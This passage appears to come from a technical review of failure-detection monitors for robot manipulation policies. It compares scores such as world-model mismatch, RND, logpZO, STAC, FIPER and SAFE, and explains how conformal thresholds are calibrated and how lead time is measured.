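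They compared their detector with several alternatives, including an adaptation of the surgical ensemble's score, which measures the change in how much three ACT policies disagree about position. Two other baselines measure how unfamiliar the current scene is. One, from Xu and colleagues, runs a flow model backwards on a single observation. The other, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to copy a fixed random network on familiar data and uses the copying error as the score. The table gives the results with the wrist camera, or for the robot's actions where a method has no separate camera score.

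| Score | All failures caught | False alarms, all tasks | Tissue retraction: failures caught | Tissue retraction: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model: mismatch with the observed frame | 95.6% | 2.5% | 39 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| The same, without the robot's actions | 83.4% | 3.8% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Unfamiliar scene (flow model) | 61.9% | 2.5% | 39 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Unfamiliar scene (RND) | 42.2% | 2.5% | 38 of 40 | 1 of 20 |
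| Change in ensemble disagreement | 32.2% | 2.5% | 26 of 40 | 1 of 20 |
| Spread of one policy's sampled action chunks | 29.4% | 0% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| World model: prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% | 33 of 40 | 4 of 20 |
| Vision-language model judging the video | 17.8% | 16.2% | 1 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| World model: spread of its predictions | 4.1% | 0% | 2 of 40 | 0 of 20 |

The world model detected about three times as many failures as the ensemble score at the same false alarm rate. On tissue retraction, the task closest to that of Thompson and colleagues, the measures of unfamiliarity did as well as the world model or nearly as well, so its advantage over them came from the other tasks. The same world model detected 95.6% of failures when the score measured how badly the observed frame fitted the model (first row), but only 4.1% when it measured how widely the model's predictions spread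 (last row).

The detector depends heavily on the camera's position. With a camera on the wrist, it caught an average of 93.4% of failures across four training runs, with an average of 4.7% false alarms. With a fixed camera, it caught only 46.2% of failures. The wrist camera detector caught 98.7% of the provoked failures but 87.8% of the natural ones. All the demonstrations came from a single operator, and none of the tests used real tissue.

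The ensemble score detected some types of failure and missed others entirely. In the needle task, it detected 19 of 20 drops but none of the 20 needle slips and none of the 20 cases where blood obscured the view. When the needle slips, the policies may still predict similar actions even though the outcome is already wrong. On the physical robot, the score detected 26 of 40 failures in tissue retraction but only 6 of 40 in shunt insertion.

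These results don't contradict the detection of 19 of 21 failures on chicken and beef. Thompson and colleagues used five networks and accepted false alarms in 21.1% of successful trials, while Huang and colleagues used three and set a much stricter threshold. Even with the permitted false alarm rate raised to 5% per task, the ensemble score detected only 34.4% of failures, but 5% is still well below 21.1%. The score also flags a jump in disagreement at any time, while Thompson and colleagues looked for disagreement that didn't fall after the first movement. None of the baselines was Monte Carlo dropout.

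The counting rule favours detection over prediction. Huang and colleagues marked when each failure began and credited a detector only if its score was above the threshold at that moment or later. On average, the world model's alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. If ensemble disagreement had risen above the threshold and fallen back before a needle slipped, that early warning would have counted as a miss.

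## Setting the alarm threshold

For each surgical task, Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest score in 19 successful rollouts. They used conformal prediction, which needs at least 19 successes to limit false alarms to 5%. The method works with any failure score, including ensemble disagreement and dropout variance, so two scores can be compared at the same false-alarm limit. But it can't make a poor score informative, and it no longer guarantees that limit when conditions change.

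### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers call a monitor calibrated when it has any of three properties:

- The scores match probabilities. Of all rollouts with a score of 0.3, 30% fail.
- The scores rank tasks by difficulty, so that the policy fails more often on tasks with higher scores.
- The threshold has a known false alarm rate.

Ranking tasks can show where a policy needs more training data, but not when to stop a particular rollout. The other two properties are directly relevant to the alarm.

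If scores match probabilities of failure, the threshold can be calculated from the time lost to calls and failures. Suppose a call for help takes one minute, a failure wastes ten, and the person who answers always prevents the failure. If the probability of failure is p, not calling loses an average of 10p minutes, so the robot should call whenever 10p is greater than 1, or p exceeds 0.1.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) trains a score of this kind to predict the probability that a vision-language-action model (VLA) will complete its task, but still uses conformal prediction to decide when to stop the robot. One reason to do so is that a false alarm can occur at every step of a rollout. If a successful rollout had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold at each of 100 steps, 63% of successes would trigger an alarm.

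A threshold can have a known false alarm rate even if the scores are not accurate probabilities of failure. For example, if scores ranged from 0 to 1 and a score of 0.3 meant a 30% risk, squaring every score would change 0.3 to 0.09, which would understate the risk. But if the threshold were squared too, the same rollouts would trigger alarms, so the false alarm rate would not change.

### A threshold from successful rollouts

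Split conformal prediction is called "split" because it sets aside some rollouts for choosing the threshold and doesn't use them to train the score. Let α be the false alarm rate the operator will accept.

1. Collect N successful rollouts.
2. Record the highest score in each.
3. Sort these N numbers from lowest to highest.
4. Use the number in position k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

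The highest score is enough because a rollout triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold.

The formula for k comes from a simple argument about ranks. Suppose the next successful rollout is exchangeable with the N earlier ones, meaning that every order of the N + 1 rollouts is equally likely. Its highest score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. It exceeds the k-th calibration score only if its rank is k + 1 or higher, which has a probability of

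(N + 1 − k) / (N + 1)

The false-alarm probability is at most α when k is at least (N + 1)(1 − α). Rounding that value up to a whole number gives the k for the lowest threshold that qualifies. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. The table applies the rule with α = 0.05.

| Successful rollouts (N) | (N + 1) × 0.95 | Threshold | Chance of a false alarm in the next success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.45 | 49th score | 2/51 = 3.9% |
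| 20 | 19.95 | 20th score, the highest | 1/21 = 4.8% |
| 19 | 19 | 19th score, the highest | 1/20 = 5.0% |
| 10 | 10.45 | none (there is no 11th score) | – |

Setting the threshold at the highest score from ten successes still leaves a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of a false alarm. With so few successes, the only way to guarantee a lower chance is never to raise an alarm. Guaranteeing 1% or less requires at least 99 successes.

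*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies this rule to robot rollouts, but some papers omit the "+ 1". Römer and colleagues (2026) use the plain 0.9 quantile of the highest scores. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also uses an uncorrected quantile and therefore calls its false alarm level approximate. The difference matters in small samples. With 20 successes, the plain 95% quantile is the 19th score, and the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended 5%.

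Even with the correction, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky set of 19 successes may contain no high scores, which makes the threshold too low. The true false alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 scores fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 50 successes and the 49th-lowest score as the threshold, the probability of exceeding 10% is about 3%.

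### What the guarantee leaves out

The argument doesn't involve failures, so it can't be used to bound the miss rate. If the failure score were a random number, the rule would still limit false alarms to 5%, but the monitor would miss about 95% of failures.

The guarantee also covers only the mixture of rollouts in the calibration set. If half the successes come from an easy task that never triggers an alarm and half from a hard task that triggers one 10% of the time, the overall false alarm rate is 5%, but an operator who runs only the hard task will see a rate of 10%. The guarantee also doesn't cover thresholds chosen by comparing successes with failures, such as those in the surgical trials of Thompson and colleagues.

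Most importantly, new successful rollouts have to resemble those used for calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, changed surroundings and changes in operator behaviour as reasons they may not, and recommends recalibrating robots in long-term use. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds only approximately on new tasks, but finds that successful rollouts score much the same there as on familiar ones. Other experiments, described below, found much larger differences.

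### FAIL-Detect and its scores

Xu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of thresholds set without failure data, using FAIL-Detect, their monitor for diffusion and flow-matching policies. FAIL-Detect computes a failure score learned from successful demonstrations and compares it with a threshold that changes during the rollout. They tried nine scores.

| Score | Computed from | A high score means |
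|---|---|---|
| logpZO | observation | a flow model turns the observation into improbable noise |
| lopO | observation | a flow model gives the observation a low probability density |
| RND | observation and actions | a network fails to copy a fixed random network |
| CFM | observation | the flow from observation to noise is curved |
| NatPN | observation | a network that estimates its own uncertainty gives a high estimate |
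| DER | observation and actions | the same, for a network that predicts actions |
| SPARC | actions | the planned movement is jerky |
| STAC | actions | successive action chunks differ where they overlap |
| PCA-kmeans | observation | the observation is far from every cluster of training observations |

In RND (random network distillation), the copying network trains on successful demonstrations, and the score is its squared error.

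The new score was logpZO. It uses flow matching in the opposite direction from a policy, starting from an observation o and moving towards random noise z. During training, the network f sees points on the straight line between the two and learns the direction of travel:

f(o + s(z − o), s) ≈ z − o, for s between 0 and 1

In use, the monitor takes a single step from the observation and measures how far from zero it lands:

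ẑ = o + f(o, 0), score = ‖ẑ‖²

The logpZO score seems to measure how badly a network performs a fixed task that it learned on familiar data, which makes it closely related to RND. At s = 0, the input contains no information about z if training pairs observations with independently drawn noise, as flow matching normally does. The best prediction of z − o is then its average, −o, so a single step should take a familiar observation close to zero. A high score means that the network has failed to output −o. Xu and colleagues instead reason that the step takes a familiar observation to something like an ordinary noise sample, and an unfamiliar one farther out.

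### A threshold that changes during the task

A constant threshold works poorly when normal scores vary during a task. Suppose successful rollouts usually score about 2 during the approach and 6 during the insertion. To avoid false alarms, the threshold must be above the normal peaks, say at 8. A score of 5 during the approach then raises no alarm, although it is highly unusual at that stage.

FAIL-Detect avoids this by dividing the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group supplies the average score μ_t at each step t and a scale m_t for the normal variation, which can be constant. For each rollout j in the second group, the monitor finds the largest deviation above the average:

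D_j = max over t of (score of rollout j at step t − μ_t) / m_t

Each rollout is again reduced to one number, so the rank argument applies. If h is the conformal threshold for these numbers, the alarm threshold at step t is

η_t = μ_t + h × m_t

With h × m_t = 2, the threshold in the example would be 4 during the approach and 8 during the insertion. One weakness is that the threshold depends on elapsed time instead of progress. If the robot is slow but otherwise fine, the monitor may compare its insertion with the lower threshold for a later, calmer phase.

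Changing the threshold had a large effect on STAC, which normally adds up its score over the rollout and compares the total with a constant. The table shows the average step at which the alarm went off in simulation under familiar conditions.

| Task | Average length of a success | STAC, constant threshold | STAC, changing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 469 | 655 | 313 |
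| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Move a can to a bin | 116 | 384 | 306 |

With the constant threshold, the alarm came long after a typical success would have ended, as expected, because the threshold must exceed the total that a normal rollout builds up by its end. The changing threshold led to earlier alarms in all eight simulated settings, but the paper's weighted accuracy rose in five and fell in three. The alarm times count from the start of the rollout, so they don't give the lead time before the failure.

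### How well FAIL-Detect worked

Xu and colleagues tested the scores on these four simulated tasks, both under normal conditions and after raising a camera by 10 cm partway through the rollout. For flow-matching policies, they ran 1,000 test rollouts per task under normal conditions and 2,000 with the raised camera. They also ran 20 to 50 rollouts per setting on a physical two-armed robot, using towel folding and spill cleanup as the tasks. They set all thresholds for a target false alarm rate of 5%.

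With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because the best score varied between settings and nobody could have known it in advance.

The logpZO score was the most consistent. In simulation, it was among the top three scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, which covered two measures of accuracy in each of the eight settings. RND was among the top three in 10 and STAC in 9. On the physical robot, logpZO was among the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons and first in 7, while RND was among the top three in 8 but never first.

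It also raised alarms quickly, ranking among the three fastest scores in seven of the eight simulated settings, while RND did so in three. Computing it took about 0.04 seconds per step. STAC took 1.45 seconds because it samples 256 action chunks each time, so the researchers left STAC out of the physical trials.

The thresholds on the physical robot were set using very few successful rollouts. After the split into two groups, between 12 and 23 rollouts remained to set h, and five of the eight configurations had fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% guarantee. With 12, no threshold can guarantee less than 1/13, or 7.7%. Xu and colleagues noticed that changing α between 0.01 and 0.1 had little effect on the physical robot, because with so few rollouts the quantile often stayed the same.

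### Familiar thresholds in unfamiliar conditions

Thresholds set under normal conditions still worked in simulation after the camera had moved, but they often failed on the physical robot when the experimenters changed the scene. The experimenters either crumpled the towel at the start and put a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot an unfamiliar green towel for the spill. With most scores, the monitor then raised many more false alarms, and in some cases it marked nearly every rollout as a failure.

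The towel policy still succeeded in 29 of 50 rollouts (58%) with the crumpled towel and the spatula. A monitor that flagged all 50 would catch the 21 failures but also interrupt the 29 successes.

The researchers noticed that successful rollouts in these conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a robot that handles glass. But if the user only needs the towel folded, these alarms were false, and the promised 5% limit on false alarms did not apply.

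Accuracy improved when the researchers set the thresholds using successful runs from the changed conditions. This works for a planned change, such as a new type of towel, but not for an unexpected one, because the operator would first have to run the policy unmonitored until it had succeeded at least 19 times.

FAIL-Detect's nine scores included neither ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout, so its results don't show whether ensembles would have coped better. The researchers left ensembles out because they require a lot of computation and because RND had outperformed them in earlier work. That work tested how well the methods recognised unfamiliar data, not how well they predicted a robot's failures. RND also caught more failures than the ensemble score in the surgical comparison by Huang and colleagues, although that ensemble had only three members.

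### Learning from labelled failures

All of FAIL-Detect's scores treat departures from normal behaviour as signs of failure. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFE* that this is too strict for VLAs, which people expect to handle unfamiliar tasks and objects. They instead train a small network, called a probe, to recognise failure from examples.

The probe takes the VLA's internal features as input, from the last layer before it produces an action. The researchers run the VLA on several tasks and label each rollout as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. The probe learns to score every step of a failed rollout high and every step of a successful one low. It has only one or two layers and trains in less than a minute. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold that changes over time, which is set as in FAIL-Detect, using successful rollouts from the training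 tasks.

Gu and colleagues held some tasks back to test whether the probe had learned something general about failure. They tested three VLAs in simulation. On a physical arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held back three tasks at a time. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Simulation: training tasks | Simulation: new tasks | Physical robot: training tasks | Physical robot: new tasks |
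|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, each step scored separately and summed | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE, network with memory | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Distance to stored features | 0.809 | 0.696 | 0.804 | 0.603 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.522 |
| RND | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.620 | 0.458 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 | – | – |

SAFE did best on new tasks, but on the physical robot even its better version's score fell from 0.868 to 0.642. On those tasks, logpZO scored close to chance and RND scored below chance.

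The table doesn't isolate the value of failure data, because Gu and colleagues also used it to train the other trained scores. For both logpZO and RND, they trained one copy on successes and another on failures, and used the difference between the two. The results therefore show that a probe used the labels better than these methods did.

In one of the two simulators used for the comparison, a rollout stops when it succeeds, so the researchers scored all rollouts of a task at the same step. This avoids the flaw that made elapsed time alone look like an accurate predictor of failure in the tests by Li and colleagues.

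The thresholds were less reliable than the scores. With SAFE, the false alarm rate on new tasks was close to the chosen level in two of five benchmarks and above it in the other three. None of the other scores kept the false alarm rate to the chosen level in all five.

### Preparing for changed conditions

If calibration fails because conditions change, one remedy is to collect rollouts under changed conditions beforehand. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, add distracting objects to a scene or reword the instruction, run the VLA again, and label the result. They add these rollouts to the data for training a SAFE-style probe, setting its threshold, or both.

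They then tested the monitors under other changes, such as new objects, clutter and different lighting. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The table gives its average over nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Monitor | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
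| Changed conditions in training only | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| Changed conditions in the threshold only | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Both | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |
| An alarm in every rollout | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |

The additional rollouts improved results in every column, mostly through their use in training. For both policies on the physical robot, the probe did best when only its training data included them. However, adding the rollouts also made the datasets larger, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

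For π0 on the physical robot, raising an alarm in every rollout gave an F1 of 0.732, higher than any of the monitors. F1 does not count rollouts in which a monitor correctly stays silent, so constant alarms score well when failures are common, and a score of 0.732 implies that about 58% of the test rollouts failed. Averaging over α up to 0.9 also includes settings that no operator would choose. At α = 0.1, F1 for π0 was only 0.169 with SAFE and 0.303 with both additions.

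The researchers also report that the area under the curve rose from 0.263 to 0.381 for π0 on the physical robot. They computed this area only over the part of the curve that their values of α reached, so these figures are not comparable with an ordinary AUROC, for which chance is 0.5.

Pooling all the changes Rajaprakash and colleagues tried, including lighting and table textures, generally worked less well than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions. They acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee for changes they did not anticipate.

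### Limits on both kinds of error

Labelled failures also make it possible to limit misses, which can't be done with successes alone. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues built a probe for this purpose, VLA-TuG, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026). Its training data include the time of each failure, and it learns only from earlier steps. The researchers reason that later steps teach a probe what a failed attempt looks like, rather than what leads to one.

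The operator chooses a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures that the monitor must catch before they happen. The method tests 181 thresholds on labelled rollouts. It accepts a threshold only if results that good would be very unlikely if either true rate were worse than its target. With 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both targets. If none passes, the method returns no threshold.

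Such confidence takes a lot of data. The smallest calibration set in the main simulated test had 66 successes. If the true false alarm rate were 10%, the chance of at most one false alarm among them would be 0.8%. Because the method tests many thresholds, it requires a chance of at most 0.25%, so a threshold would pass only if it produced no false alarms.

The table compares this joint method with the conformal rule for the same probe. "Caught early" is the share of failures with an alarm at or before the labelled time. The new tasks were not in the training or calibration data.

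| Method and false alarm limit | Runs with a threshold | Familiar tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: caught early | New tasks: false alarms | New tasks: caught early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 10% | 14 of 14 | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Conformal, 20% | 14 of 14 | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Joint, 20%, with at least 35% caught early | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
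| Joint, 30%, with at least 45% caught early | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |

At a 10% limit on false alarms, the joint method couldn't certify any useful target for early detection in at least half the runs. At limits from 15% to 50%, false alarms on new tasks stayed within the limit in 40% to 86% of the runs with a joint threshold, compared with 0% to 21% for the conformal rule.

Podolinsky and colleagues present this as an advantage of joint calibration, but most of it seems to come from a more cautious threshold. On new tasks, the joint method with a 20% limit performed almost exactly like the conformal rule with a 10% limit. On familiar tasks, the conformal rule exceeded its limit in 29% to 43% of runs, but it guarantees only the average false alarm rate, which was never more than 0.1 percentage points above the limit. The joint method's real benefits are that it gives a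 stronger guarantee on familiar tasks and withholds that guarantee when the data can't support it.

Limits on both errors also give a lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct. If a share π of all rollouts fails, at least a share β of failures triggers an alarm, and at most a share α of successes does, then

share of alarms that are correct ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With α = 0.2, β = 0.35 and these tests' failure rate of about 58%, the bound is 71%. For a policy that fails in 10% of rollouts, it would be 16%.

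On a physical arm, each calibration set contained only 12 to 14 successes, so even the conformal rule had no threshold for false alarm limits below about 7%, and the joint method could not certify useful targets. The probe was also weak on new tasks there. Averaged over false alarm rates from 0% to 40%, it caught 25.8% of failures early, compared with 25.1% for the version of SAFE with memory. A monitor that flagged rollouts at random at the first step would catch 20%.

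### The cost of failure data

The main argument against using failures is that they are hard to collect and no collection covers every kind. Xu and colleagues describe a single policy for putting a square nut on a peg that failed in several ways. Sometimes the nut slipped out of the gripper, early or late, sometimes it ended up tilted on the peg, and sometimes the robot never picked it up. A monitor trained on some of these failures may not recognise the others. Provoking failures on a physical robot can also break things, and a good policy fails too rarely to supply many examples.

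Supporters of failure data can answer that labels are now cheap. SAFE needs only one label per rollout. Podolinsky and colleagues had a Gemini model watch the videos and mark when and how each failure happened, for about one cent per failed rollout. That price doesn't include running the robot, but robots in use produce failures anyway. Simulation can supply more failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe entirely in simulation and set its threshold with physical rollouts. Its average F1 was 0.523, compared with 0.478 for a probe trained on their small set of physical rollouts.

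The incompleteness of failure collections is the more serious problem, as SAFE's drop from 0.868 to 0.642 on new physical tasks suggests. But collections of successes are incomplete too, which is why FAIL-Detect raised so many false alarms over a crumpled towel. Measuring a monitor's miss rate also requires some labelled failures, even if the monitor learns only from successes.

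## How early the warning comes

Measuring lead time requires a record of when each failure began, which many robot datasets don't include. Researchers therefore often report detection time, which runs from the start of the rollout to the first alarm. An alarm at 8 seconds has the same detection time whether it predicts a drop that happens at 10 seconds or only detects one that happened at 6.

### How a slower monitor can look faster

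Average detection times usually exclude the failures a monitor missed. Suppose each rollout can last up to 20 seconds, and two monitors are tested on the same four failures.

| Failure | When it happens | Alarm from monitor A | Alarm from monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object slips | 6 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| Object slips | 8 s | 5 s | 6 s |
| Part jams | 15 s | 11 s | none |
| Part jams | 18 s | 13 s | none |
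| Mean detection time | – | 8 s | 5 s |

Monitor A raised every alarm earlier, but B's average is three seconds lower because it includes only the quick failures. Comparing only the failures that both monitors caught corrects for this, giving 4 seconds for A and 5 for B. Alternatively, a miss can be counted as an alarm at the time limit, which raises B's mean to 12.5 seconds. Timestep-wise accuracy implicitly treats misses this way, since a miss and an alarm at the last moment both receive no credit.

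The same effect may appear in published results. In the T-block task, Römer and colleagues report that logpZO raised its alarms after 26% of the maximum time on average, and FIPER after 32%. But logpZO caught only 17% of the failures, while FIPER caught 98%. They put a detection time in brackets if the monitor caught fewer than 40% of failures or raised false alarms in more than 60% of successes.

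Lead time is measured back from the failure rather than from the start of the run, so it depends on when the failure is labeled as beginning. Suppose a robot starts hovering uselessly at 8 seconds and runs out of time at 20. An alarm at 13 seconds is 5 seconds late if the label marks the start of the hovering, but 7 seconds early if it marks the time limit.

The rule for ending a rollout also affects how accurate an alarm appears. Li and colleagues ran 816 new rollouts of the VLA GR00T N1.7 and scored their clock, an alarm based only on elapsed time. Its balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every rollout had the same length and 0.965 when rollouts stopped at success. In 21 of the 25 published sets of rollouts they also examined, such an alarm could reach a balanced accuracy of at least 0.76.

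### Unfamiliar observations and scattered actions

FIPER combines a novelty score for the observations with a spread score for the actions, and needs no examples of failure.

The novelty score is the copying error from random network distillation (RND), trained on a few successful rollouts. RND takes the policy's encoding of the camera images and robot state as input, rather than the raw images, so details the policy has learned to ignore affect the score less.

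The spread score is action-chunk entropy (ACE). At each decision, the policy samples between 30 and 256 action chunks. For each future step in the chunk, ACE divides the space of gripper positions into cells of a fixed size and calculates

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of samples that fall in cell c. It then adds up the entropies of all the steps.

Suppose the cells are 0.5 cm wide, and half the samples would move the gripper 3 cm to the left of a mug and the other half 3 cm to the right. The samples fill two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. If they were spread evenly over a strip 4 cm wide, they would fill eight cells and the entropy would be 3 bits. Variance would rank the two cases in the opposite order, at 9 cm² for the clear choice between left and right and about 1.3 cm² for the vaguer, even spread.

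FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a sliding window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. A single odd image therefore has little effect. The chosen windows were 25 and 50 decisions long, but the longest rollout in one task had 22 decisions, so both sums covered the whole rollout in that task.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing the T-shaped block) and two physical ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). They changed block sizes, target positions and starting positions to provoke failures. The table shows averages over the five tasks, with detection time as a share of the maximum rollout length.

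| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Timestep-wise accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| ACE alone | 92% | 44% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| RND on observations alone | 89% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| RND on actions | 43% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
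| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

Requiring both signals reduced false alarms but delayed detection. With the same type of threshold, when either signal could trigger the alarm, the monitor caught every failure after 2% of the maximum time but interrupted 95% of the successful rollouts.

FIPER's early alarms also depended on a threshold without a conformal guarantee. With a conformal threshold that changed over time, FIPER caught 72% of failures instead of 92%, false alarms fell to 16%, and the mean detection time rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Römer and colleagues conclude that conformal thresholds "detect rather than predict failures".

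The reported timing is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each method's window and threshold type using the test rollouts. When Li and colleagues chose them on one half of the rollouts and tested on the other, FIPER's timestep-wise accuracy fell by 0.04 on average. The drop is twice FIPER's lead over ACE alone, though the other methods might lose accuracy too. The two physical tasks had only 20 test rollouts each.

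Li and colleagues also tested whether FIPER's alarms carry information beyond elapsed time. At each moment tested, they kept only the rollouts still running and checked which had already triggered an alarm. An alarm based only on elapsed time would have a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5, because it treats all these rollouts alike. At a quarter of the maximum time, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 for sorting, 0.601 for stacking and 0.669 for the rope. On the T-block task it was 0.533, and FIPER didn't clearly beat chance at any of the moments tested.

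These figures are low partly because the test comes so early, and many alarms came later. Some failures also have no visible sign at the start. In the rope task, the experimenters sometimes twisted the rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first images looked normal, and the problem appeared only after the robot had laid down one end and the rope sprang back.

### Waiting for the next action chunk

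The monitor STAC (statistical temporal action consistency) compares a policy's current plan with the one it made a moment earlier. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for diffusion policies. In the chair task, the policy predicts a chunk of 16 actions, executes four, and then predicts a new chunk of 16. The last 12 actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one. STAC samples many chunks at both times and measures the statistical distance between the two sets of overlapping actions.

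*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* explains that in familiar conditions, a policy should anticipate the effects of its actions well, so its next plan should agree with its last one. Large distances between successive plans should therefore go along with later failure. But the distance can also jump when nothing is wrong. Before the robot reaches the T-shaped block, half the sampled chunks may go left and half right. Once it has moved left, nearly all of them go left, which increases the distance. Römer and colleagues blame this effect for STAC's poor results on their simulated tasks, where it caught fewer than half the failures.

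STAC's alarms are late for two reasons. It can't compute a score until the policy has executed part of one chunk and predicted the next. The larger delay arises because STAC adds up the distances over the whole rollout. Suppose successful rollouts contain 20 comparisons with a distance of about 1 each, and the threshold for the sum is 22. If a policy becomes erratic after ten comparisons and the distance rises to 3, the sum passes 22 only at the fifth erratic comparison. If the robot stalls and the distance stays at 1, the alarm comes at comparison 23, only because the rollout has lasted too long.

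Li and colleagues applied the same rule to their clock, using the rollouts that Agia and colleagues had released. The clock reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 to 1.00, and no version of STAC was clearly better in any set they could assess. Among simulated T-block rollouts still running at a quarter of the maximum time, STAC scored between 0.49 and 0.63. The FAIL-Detect experiments showed that STAC can raise alarms much earlier with a threshold that changes during the rollout.

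Agia and colleagues designed STAC to detect erratic behaviour, because a robot moving erratically can knock things over within moments. For robots that stall or steadily do the wrong thing, they added a vision-language model that judges from video whether the task is progressing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. They argue that this delay is acceptable because a stalled robot does not need urgent help.

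### Why an average hides a brief spike

Some monitors for VLAs average the uncertainty over a whole rollout. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, argue that averaging hides the few critical moments. They studied OpenVLA, which outputs each action as seven numbers (three for displacement, three for rotation and one for the gripper) and chooses each number from 256 possible values. They compute their scores from the entropy of each choice.

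Suppose two rollouts last 200 steps each. In the successful one, the entropy is 1.0 except for one harmless step at 4.0. In the failed one, it is 0.9 except for ten steps at 3.0 when the gripper misses the object.

| Summary of the rollout | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all steps | 1.015 | 1.005 |
| Highest single step | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest mean over any 60 steps in a row | 1.05 | 1.25 |

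Only the last summary gives the failure the higher score. The overall mean dilutes the ten bad steps, and the single-step maximum picks up the harmless step. In the experiments too, the single-step maximum did worse than the mean.

Tang and colleagues made two further changes. Motion weighting multiplies the entropy of an action component by 0.9 if that component has just changed sign and by 0.1 if it has not, because they expect a shaking arm to be likely to fail. Per-axis weights let some of the seven components count up to ten times as much as others. An automatic search chooses these weights, the window length and the strength of the motion weighting, using rollouts labelled as successes or failures.

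The table gives the AUROC on four groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO, the benchmark that LIBERO-Plus modifies. LIBERO-10 contains the longest tasks.

| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the rollout | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Sliding-window maximum | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Motion weighting of the mean | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.508 |
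| Window and motion weighting | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| The same with per-axis weights | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement came from the window, which raised the AUROC by 0.18 on average. Motion weighting added less than 0.02, and the tuned per-axis weights added about 0.03, nearly all of it on LIBERO-10. The search gave the gripper the highest possible weight in all four groups, which makes sense because many failures happen during a grasp.

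The evidence that shaking signals failure is weaker. In the Object and Goal groups, the search reversed the motion weighting, so uncertainty during shaking counted for much less than during smooth motion. Part of the window's benefit could also come from rollout length. A longer rollout contains more windows, so its maximum tends to be higher, and failed rollouts are longer whenever successful ones stop early.

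A sliding window can work during a rollout, but Tang and colleagues scored only complete rollouts and report no lead times. Their best windows lasted roughly 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, though an alarm could come sooner after uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 1.1 in the example, the 60-step mean would trigger an alarm six steps, or about 0.3 seconds, into the spike. But Tang and colleagues describe the spikes as occurring near the onset of failure, which could leave little time to act.

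### Alarms from a sudden rise in uncertainty

*LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports actual lead times before labelled failures. LM-X is a VLA with about 6 billion parameters, trained on more than 20,000 hours of robot data to predict its own progress, the movement up to the next important event, and the uncertainty of its actions.

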